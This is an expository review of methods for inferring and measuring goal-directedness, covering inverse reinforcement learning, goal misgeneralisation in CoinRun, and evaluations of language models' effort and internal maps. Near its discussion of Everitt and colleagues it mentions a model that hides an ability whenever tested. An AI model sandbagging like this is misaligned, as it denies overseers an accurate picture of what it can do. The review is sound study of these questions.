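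The procedure also handles the ball in the bowl more convincingly than Nagel's condition does. If someone lines the bowl with felt, the same force moves the ball less far, and the ball may stop short of the bottom. A robot pushing the ball to the bottom would push harder to make up for the felt, but gravity doesn't pull harder, so there is no arrow from the way the ball responds to forces back to the way the forces arise.

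### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available policy and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. In practice, a mouse may adapt slowly or only partly, and an experimenter can't change most of these dependencies.

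The proof also excludes some arrangements of agents. If a person and a robot share one utility, the procedure treats them as a single agent. It fails to detect an agent that can affect its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy.

A system that doesn't adapt may not have detected the change. The mouse learns about it from repeated trials, and an experimenter can tell a human. With an unfamiliar system, the experimenter may not know how to inform it of the change, and then can't distinguish a system with no goal from one that has a goal but is still acting on old information.

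If somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold, making it even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent under the definition. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

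The same reasoning applies to the rock, if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe, and to the steering box. If someone reversed the wires to its motor, the box would drive the marker away from cell 6, but an engineer who knew about the reversal would have built the box to compensate. This is a sensible account of design purpose, but it leaves out that the box can still return the marker to cell 6 after a push, and hold it there on a tilted row, even if the engineer died years ago. Kenton and colleagues' test shows whether a system can adjust its rule when its actions come to have different effects. It seems too strict as a test of whether the system is steering towards anything.

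### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. They illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a workshop builds from it, and whether its readings are correct.

A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings finds that the blueprint would have been different if the workshop had read blueprints by another convention, or if people had measured temperature on another scale. The procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint and finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. A third modeller includes the blueprint and the thermometer but not the readings. The blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to have a certain kind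 of thermometer.

All three descriptions are reasonable, and the modellers needn't disagree about the result of any experiment. They would all expect a change of scale to lead to a different thermometer. The second modeller's "thermometer" includes the designer's work because the model has no other variable for it. The dependence on variables is therefore fairly harmless, at least in this case. If a goal is missing from the model, the label moves to whatever was leading to it, and if a decision is missing, to whatever followed from it.

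The dependence matters more when the variables are too coarse for the experiment. Suppose a modeller records only whether the marker is in the left or right half of the row. Moving the marker from cell 6 to cell 8 doesn't register as a change, and neither does its return. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds any agents. They recommend using only variables that the modeller knows how to measure and change, and ensuring that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. This prevents some mistakes, but many sets of variables will meet both requirements.

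### Moving the target

The interventions so far interfere with everything around the target, but an observer can also try to change the target itself. *The ground of optimization* calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. A robot that carries a vase to one spot will carry it to another if somebody changes a few locations in its memory. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball in a valley roll to a different place, since that requires reshaping the valley. Flint places the tree between these two cases, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

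Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like the idea of an agent. Kenton and colleagues doubt that it can show which part of a system makes the decisions, because changing almost anything will change the distribution of outcomes. Requiring the altered system to be equally robust partly answers this objection, since most changes to a robot's memory just break the robot. But a railway switch still meets this requirement. Moving it by a few centimetres sends every train on the line to a different town just as reliably, and the track has no representation of either town.

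A fever is a natural example of retargeting. Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3*, a supplement to a physiology textbook, describes how the set point of a mammal's temperature control jumps up at the start of a fever and falls back at the end. Throughout, the body shivers when it is colder than the set point and sweats when it is warmer. A temperature reading alone can't show that the target has moved, because a runner on a hot day may have the same temperature as a patient with a fever. But the runner sweats to lose heat, while a patient whose fever is still rising shivers.

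A reader of Flint's essay noticed that some parts of a system are better places to intervene than others. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Turning up the dial moves the target, and so does tampering with the sensor. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, the room will settle at 23. With a more powerful heater, the room still settles at 20 degrees but gets there sooner. The reader suggested that a system's goal might be located at the last place in the causal chain where a change still shifts the states the system ends up in.

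This suggestion works well for the faulty box with a 7 in its memory. Changing the stored number or the sensor changes the cell where the marker stops, and a stronger motor doesn't. The last place where a change has this effect is where the box compares the number with the reading. But the rule has exceptions even for thermostats. Suppose the relay between the thermostat and the heater sticks, so that the heater stays on for ten minutes after each signal to stop. The room will then be above 20 degrees most of the time. The relay comes after the comparison, so by the reader's rule part of the goal would be in the relay. It seems better to call the sticking a fault, but that means deciding what the thermostat was aiming at before looking for where its aim is stored.

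## Why behaviour fits many targets

Suppose the observer has pushed the marker around, tilted the row and concluded that the box does steer. The marker ends at cell 6 every time. Cell 6 is also the only red cell and the third cell from the right end, so the box could be aiming for cell 6, for the red cell or for the third cell from the right. The observer has to change the row to find out which, because all three targets are the same cell in every run on this row.

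| Change to the row | Final cell if the target is cell 6 | If it is the third cell from the right | If it is the red cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two more cells at the right end | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Cell 3 painted red instead of cell 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Both changes | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Making both changes distinguishes all three targets in a single run. Training can leave the same ambiguity in an AI system, as it did in the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far right. Each of these three targets implies a definite prediction about an altered row, unlike a target invented after the run. Some rival targets imply the same behaviour however the observer alters the row.

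### Rewards that change nothing

The usual model in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system receives a reward at every tick and maximises the total. A reward t ticks away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. A low discount factor gives later rewards much less weight than immediate ones.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. They first assumed that the observer knows the whole policy and what every action does, and is right to think the policy optimal. A reward then fits if, in every state, no action has a higher expected total reward than the one the policy chooses. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits because every action then gives the same total. So even this observer can't rule out that the box is indifferent between the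 cells and takes the marker to cell 6 anyway.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best actions by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the zero reward, but only by convention, because the system's behaviour doesn't show that its second-best options were much worse than its best.

A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had described a larger family of equivalent rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

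R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Each tick adds γΦ for the state it ends in. The next tick subtracts Φ for the same state, discounted by γ because it comes one tick later, so the two terms cancel. Over a long run, only −Φ for the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the system does.

Suppose the box receives a reward of 1 for each tick that ends with the marker on cell 6, its discount factor is 0.9, and Φ is ten times the cell number.

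| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Staying at 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 6 to 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 to 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Staying at 8 | 0 | −8 |

Stopping at cell 6 is still the best the box can do, though the last column alone might suggest a preference for moving right and against standing still. From cell 2, going to cell 6 and staying there is worth 7.29 under the original reward and −12.71 under the shaped one. Continuing to cell 8 and staying there is worth 0.73 and −19.27 respectively. Shaping lowers both values by exactly 20, the value of Φ at cell 2.

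While the discount factor stays at 0.9, the two rewards are the same target written differently, since they rank all runs from a given start alike. If the factor falls to 0.5, the original reward still makes cell 6 the best place to stop, but under the shaped reward, staying at cell 6 for ever is worth −10, while going on to cell 8 and staying there is worth 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that adding any term without this form changes the optimal policy for some dynamics and some original reward. An observer who doesn't know the dynamics can therefore rely only on potential shaping and rescaling to alter a reward without changing the optimal policy.

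### A goal and a belief for every policy

Those results assume that the system's beliefs about its surroundings are true and that the observer knows this. If the observer has to infer the beliefs as well, many more descriptions fit the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues drop the assumption, but their observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including the probabilities if it responds at random, so it would learn nothing by giving the system a new input.

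Every system fits some imagined environment and some idea of success, because the observer can imagine an environment in which success is impossible whatever the system does. No other behaviour would do better there, just as no behaviour does better than another when the reward is always zero.

Every deterministic policy has a description that makes it the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that no policy that chooses at random has such a description. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected score is a weighted average of theirs. It can therefore be optimal only if the policies in the mixture are optimal too, so it is never the only optimal policy.

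For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from it lowers the chance of success. Suppose inputs arrive at random and the system has a fresh 50 per cent chance of success at each tick, but gets no further chances once it does anything the policy doesn't prescribe. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs from it at the fourth tick has had three chances, so it succeeds with probability 7/8.

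By this standard, clockwork has a specifying goal but a mouse that sometimes chooses at random does not, so having such a goal has little to do with agency. McGregor and colleagues take the result to cast doubt on attempts, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. As a criticism of Orseau and colleagues' comparison, this is too hasty, because the comparison penalises complicated goals, while the theorem allows a goal of any length.

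The result also depends on allowing the system to be any policy. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So among memoryless policies, a random one can be the only optimum. McGregor and colleagues make this point with a version of this problem, known as the absent-minded driver.

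Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behaviour. In one of McGregor and colleagues' examples, a system succeeds at the first tick with probability 0.9 but can't tell whether it has. It then chooses between action A, which brings a second success if the first attempt worked, and action B, which brings a first success if the first attempt failed. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, even though A would succeed nine times in ten. An observer who sees it choose B could say either that it believes the first attempt failed, or that it thinks the first attempt probably worked and doesn't care about succeeding twice.

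### A goal and a way of pursuing it

People make mistakes, so an observer inferring their goals can't assume that they act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, therefore split a policy into a reward and a *planner*. The planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it may be excellent, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce.

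The two readings of the faulty box are two such pairs, a reward for cell 7 with a planner that misjudges positions, and a reward for cell 6 with a planner that makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann add three degenerate pairs, which exist for any deterministic policy:

- The reward is zero, and the planner ignores it and always produces the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
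- The reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the first pair the box has no goal, in the second its goal is to do exactly what it does, and in the third its goal is to avoid everything it does, but it always chooses the worst option for that goal.

Preferring simpler pairs does little to rule out these degenerate ones, even though they look contrived. Any pair that produces the policy also describes it, once someone adds the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward". No pair can therefore be shorter than the shortest description of the policy by more than a fixed number of bits. Each degenerate pair consists of that shortest description and a short wrapper, so it is within a fixed number of bits of the minimum, and the correct pair can't be much shorter.

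Suppose a person has a goal and a planning method, and the shortest description of their policy is a program that contains both. The degenerate planner-reward pair with zero reward puts that whole program inside the planner. A simplicity prior may therefore lead the observer to the right program without identifying which part of it is the goal. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few extra bits. The observer then can't tell whether the person wants an outcome and pursues it well, or hates it and pursues it anyway because their planner reverses the goal.

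Armstrong and Mindermann expect the correct pair to be longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to separate a person's mistakes from their wishes, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. This is plausible but unproven. Even a fixed difference in length can matter a great deal in a prior, since 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. The argument therefore shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee the right answer, but not how often it would give one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply, for example about what counts as a mistake.

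### What several environments can identify

An observer who knows how a system plans can learn a lot about its target by changing its environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose what each action does and see the system's optimal policy in each new environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

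Gambles can illustrate the method. Suppose cell 6 is the best and cell 1 the worst, and set their rewards at 1 and 0. The observer rigs the row so that one action leaves the marker on cell 5 permanently, while another sends it permanently to cell 6 with probability p and to cell 1 otherwise. If the box starts choosing the gamble when p rises above 0.9, the reward for cell 5 is 0.9. Each test can halve the range of possible values, so ten tests determine the reward to within about a thousandth. The observer can run tests like this in many states of one environment at once, which helps explain why Amin and Singh need only a logarithmic number of experiments.

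This identifies the reward up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, the same freedom that utilities always have. The observer must also assume that the system isn't indifferent to everything, because a constant reward makes all choices equally good and so fits any behaviour. The reward must depend only on states. If it could also depend on moves between states, experiments with the same discount factor could never rule out potential shaping, because the shaping terms cancel whatever effects the actions have.

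Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a system that chooses partly at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. This changes the problem, because a system with zero reward would choose evenly among its actions, and the observer could see that it doesn't. For any policy π of this kind, the rewards that fit in a single environment are

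r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ sets how random the choices are, E is the average over the next state s′, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. The last two terms have the same form as potential shaping with the sign reversed. The box's row has eight cells, so eight numbers remain free.

If the observer also sees the same system with a second discount factor, the two versions of the formula must give the same r for every state and action, because the reward hasn't changed. On the row, this gives 22 equations, one for each move the marker can make, in 16 unknowns. They leave only a constant added to every reward undetermined. Watching the system in two sufficiently different environments has the same effect. The unit is no longer free because the observer is assumed to know λ, so the amount of randomness shows how much each difference matters to the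 system.

An observer might change a system's effective patience by ending its runs at random. If the box has a discount factor of 0.9 and each run has a 4/9 chance of ending after every tick, the box should act as if its discount factor were 0.5. It would then head for cell 8 with the shaped reward but still stop at cell 6 with the original one. The box's behaviour will change only if its planning accounts for the chance that a run ends early.

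Neither theorem removes the planner problem, because both assume a particular planner. A system that minimises the negative of a reward behaves identically to one that maximises the reward, in every environment and at every discount factor, so no experiment of either kind can distinguish them.

### Kosoy's weighting of goals

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal combines simplicity with a measure of achievement. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk in which she sets out a plan for an AI that would work out its user's goals, gives the weight of a utility function U for a system with policy G as

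P(U) ∝ 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well as G by U)

where K(U) is the description length of U. The weight is high if U is simple and few policies would satisfy it as well as the system's own. *PreDCA* explains the probability in words as the chance that a random policy does worse, but this must be a slip. The formula counts policies that do at least as well, and only that version gives a skilled system a high score.

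In a small example, a policy for the box is a table that gives a final cell for each of the eight starting cells. There are 8<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>24</sup>, such tables, and we assume a random policy is equally likely to be any of them. The utility is the share of starting cells from which the marker ends up in an acceptable cell. The box always takes the marker to cell 6. The description lengths below are invented for the example.

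| Possible goal | Length in bits | Share of policies that do at least as well | Weight | Probability among these goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 6 | 8 | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>16</sup> | 64% |
| The red cell | 9 | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>15</sup> | 32% |
| The third cell from the right | 12 | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>12</sup> | 4% |
| Any cell in the right half | 6 | 2<sup>−8</sup> | 2<sup>2</sup> | under 0.01% |
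| Any cell at all | 1 | 1 | 2<sup>−1</sup> | under 0.01% |
| Cell 6 until next June, then cell 1 | 30 | 2<sup>−24</sup> | 2<sup>−6</sup> | under 0.01% |

The formula rules out the empty goal, because every policy satisfies it, and the contrived goal, because it takes too long to describe. It is much less useful for deciding whether the goal is cell 6 or the red cell. The box satisfies both perfectly, so they differ only in the length of their descriptions, and a modeller whose language described colours more briefly than positions would reverse their order. Repainting the row is a better way to decide between the two.

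The observer's concepts can distort the lengths more seriously. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* describes a hypothetical observer who knows only Newtonian physics and watches an agent that understands quantum mechanics. If the agent builds quantum computers, the observer sees it assembling peculiar arrangements of matter and may conclude that it strongly prefers exactly those arrangements, because the observer's language cannot express the agent's simple goal.

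The result also depends on how one draws a random policy. Consider clockwork that shifts the marker four cells to the right, or as far as the row allows. Suppose the goal "leave the marker where this clockwork would leave it" takes 14 bits to describe. Only one table in 2<sup>24</sup> does as well at this goal, so the goal gets a weight of 2<sup>10</sup> and the clockwork looks like a capable agent pursuing it. If the draw favours simpler policies, this advantage disappears, because a policy with a 14-bit description has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−14</sup>. But the steering box loses its advantage too, since "end at cell 6" takes about as many bits to describe as a policy as it does as a goal.

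With that draw, a system gets a high weight only if its policy is much harder to produce than its goal is to state. A short program that tries every possible plan would make almost any optimal policy count as easy to produce, so Kosoy has also considered versions that penalise computing time. Mistaken agents remain a problem, as a reader of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* pointed out using the example of the button that destroys paintings.

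Kosoy's wider theory restricts which goals an observer can consider. The proposal builds on a framework that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Filan that preferences in this framework depend only on which computations are running and what they output, so an agent can't prefer a real paperclip to an accurate simulation of one. It also can't prefer that a program not run, a restriction she called the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. These rules exclude some rival goals by assumption, and they would also exclude the goal of someone who simply wanted a certain kind of suffering not to exist.

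### How detailed is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the list of rival goals that fit the same behaviour has no natural end. They describe a goal as a set of propositions that the system tries to make true, and ask how anyone could distinguish it from a goal with one more proposition. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, either to eat now or to claim for later. It may want the protein, or only to avoid hunger.

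Replacing a proposition with a similar one also causes problems. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether cream cheese, or legal ownership of some cheese, would satisfy a system's goal of obtaining cheese. They think answering such questions in general would require precise definitions of goals, which would be impractical and might not extend beyond toy examples.

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but their measure can still give different goals the same score. If every policy that gets the cheese in the model also gets it before dark, "cheese" and "cheese before dark" always have the same value, so they receive the same score.

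Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a further reason to deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They don't think looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode their goals directly, since many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing. But the classifiers may be at fault, since running examples of both tasks through each network would probably have shown which task it had learned.

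Experiments can help answer many of the questions about the mouse. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, delay the meal or feed the mouse beforehand. The results can favour the less detailed goal as well as the more detailed one. If the mouse runs equally hard for cheddar, mozzarella and cream cheese, and picks among them at random when it has the choice, its target doesn't include the type of cheese.

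If a goal might or might not include each of ten independent details, there are 1,024 possible goals. Ten experiments could be enough to choose between them if each settles one detail, but someone can then propose an eleventh detail. Some proposed goals also can't be tested yet. For example, nothing the box does before next June can refute "cell 6 until next June, then cell 1", so the observer has to either reject that goal for its complexity or wait until June to test it.

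Behaviour can leave questions about a system's goal open without making the answers depend on the observer. Measuring a table to the nearest millimetre leaves its length in micrometres open, but the table still has an objective length. If repainting the cells makes no difference to where the marker stops, that is true for every observer, including those who would never have thought of repainting them. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly against the idea that a system has one complete goal that settles every such question. A mouse that has never encountered mozzarella may have no settled attitude to it, and offering the mouse some may create one.

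They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An experimenter could offer it white cheese and a yellow sponge. If it runs to the sponge, it may want yellow things and have good judgement, or want cheese and have bad judgement, which is the planner problem again. Letting the mouse learn from the result can help. If it ignores sponges after biting a few, it wanted something that sponges lack, and the first bite was a mistake. If it still collects them after biting a hundred, an observer can still say that it wants cheese, but only by assuming an error that experience never corrects.

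## The tests applied to trained AI systems

Researchers who train an AI system know what they rewarded it for, but they may not know what it ended up aiming at, because several targets can earn the same rewards. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same moves.

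Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the network kept its skills in the new levels without pursuing the intended goal.

How often the agent missed the coin doesn't clearly show whether it was aiming for the coin, because a character can pick one up just by running into it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

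Moving the coin doesn't show whether the character is aiming to run right or to reach the end wall. To distinguish these targets, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inspected the network and took the critic's estimates for its goal would have wrongly predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

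The CoinRun network might also run right by following a good set of rules for running and jumping, without having a target. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, an agent model must predict the system's behaviour better than a device model does, a comparison taken from Orseau and colleagues. They tested this on a simple grid, where paths to the goal's old location favoured the agent model by about 8 million to 1. But they had generated those paths with a script, and they considered the calculation impractical for complex environments, so whether the CoinRun network has a target remains open.

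In another experiment, they trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. Seeking yellow things and seeking diagonal lines would have earned the same rewards in training, so something about the network or the training method must have favoured colour.

Fairly small changes to training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels made the network much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then went to coins wherever they were.

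### Inability or lack of effort

The CoinRun network was clearly capable of reaching most coins. When a language model fails at a task, it is less obvious whether it lacked the ability or was aiming at something else. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure doesn't separate these cases. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score whether it has a poor sense of smell, or a perfect one but little appetite.

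Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a system achieves with the best it could achieve given its capabilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its capabilities allow − random score)

GD stands for goal-directedness. The scores are averages, and the random score comes from choosing actions at random. Suppose the first mouse's nose is right 80 per cent of the time and the mouse always follows it. No mouse with that nose could do better, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. The second mouse could find the cheese every time but finds it only 80 per cent of the time, so its GD is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

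Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with the stone that craves cheese but can't move. But the formula gives zero divided by zero, because the best the stone can do is no better than chance. Leaving the score undefined seems right, since the stone's behaviour provides no evidence either way.

To estimate a language model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues divided tasks into parts and tested the model on each part separately. One task was to build the tallest tower from two simulated blocks, chosen from three, four or five. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then added similar errors to the heights of all the blocks and stacked the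 two that seemed tallest, which gave the tower the model should have been able to build. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, so a model that could have averaged 17 but actually averaged 16.5 would have a GD of 0.75.

The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The third also required building the towers, while some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The fourth added measuring the blocks to all this.

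Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring were small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

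No model built the two towers perfectly under the disruptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD on that task because they had made similar mistakes in a separate test where they only had to build, so their failures look like inability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect in the separate test but did no better than the others in the full task.

This partly answers the objection that a model may fail because it lacks an ability, not because it has a different goal. A low GD is evidence that a model had an ability and didn't use it, but it doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.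 Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its capabilities allowed.

The estimate of a model's capabilities also comes from its behaviour. If the model is equally careless in the separate tests, the estimate will be too low and the model will seem to be doing its best. Everitt and colleagues must therefore assume that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones. This is plausible for a model that is only careless, but not for one that hides an ability whenever someone tests it.

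### A language model on a grid

A model may also use all its abilities and still make a poor move because it has misread its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues) tries to allow for this by judging the model's moves against its internal picture of the situation. The paper tests GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model. The model saw a whole grid as text, with symbols for itself, the walls and the goal, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time.

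Arghal and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which had 7 to 15 cells on each side and ranged from completely open to mazes with no loops. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, as expected if it was trying to reach the goal and sometimes failing. They had also tried a version that hid parts of the grid until the model came near them. Both the model and the more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking then retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. They dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether such mistakes came from inability or from a lack of goal-directedness.

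Arghal and colleagues next altered each grid without changing its difficulty, by mirroring it, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging its rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. They conclude that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the grids.

The transformations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the model slightly preferred moving right, and the original goals lay to the left as often as to the right, mirroring would make about half the grids easier for it and half harder. A test for an overall change would not detect this preference. On the smallest grids, about 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, which is better evidence against a strong preference of this kind.

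Adding keys and doors produced clearer signs of a competing target. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes to the goal, it chose the route with a useless key 67 per cent of the time.

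Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instructions. But the instructions also included a fairly long explanation of how to pick up keys and open doors. The model may have gone to the key because it took this explanation as a recommendation, in which case it was pursuing the assigned goal with a mistaken idea of how to reach it. Repeating the test without the explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

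### Comparing its moves with its map

Arghal and colleagues used *probes* to find out how the model represented the grid. Probes are small classifiers trained to extract information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Each probe used the activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as containing the model, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions.

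They could then calculate the best move on both the decoded map and the true grid. The last column of the table gives the share of mistaken moves that would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that the decoded map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
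| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues report that the decoded map explains 58 per cent of mistakes on average, and infer that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is the right kind of test for a system like the cat at the empty mousehole. But the average gives each grid size equal weight, and mistakes were most common in the mazes, where the map explains little more than a third of them. Some matches must also be accidental, because one or two of the four possible moves are optimal in most positions.

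The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at almost every density. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, it should have predicted the moves at least as well. The most likely explanation is that the probe misses information that the model uses. Arghal and colleagues also allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, and the maps then accounted for more moves than the true grid did. They think this suggests that the model plans with some uncertainty about where things are. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal on at least one map.

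As the model reasoned, its activations lost information about the grid and the later part of the route, and gained information about the next step. The accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a probe for the model's next move improved from about 42 to 66 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the activations after the reasoning would therefore underestimate how much the model had represented about its goal.

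A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer did change it, but this is close to showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal. Even a perfect probe for the goal's position wouldn't show that the model was aiming for it, since a model that avoided the goal would also need information about its position.

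### A classifier for goal-directedness

Arghal and colleagues started with a goal they had written into the instructions, whereas Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without naming a goal. They consider choosing a policy either completely at random or by drawing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from the second method rather than the first. A stricter version compares policies for *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, with policies for ordinary rewards, because sparse rewards should require a system to plan further ahead.

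A classifier that learns to tell which method produced a policy can estimate this ratio. In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. The classifiers could separate optimised policies from random ones, but Xu and Rivera found that their methods could not adequately separate sparse rewards from ordinary ones.

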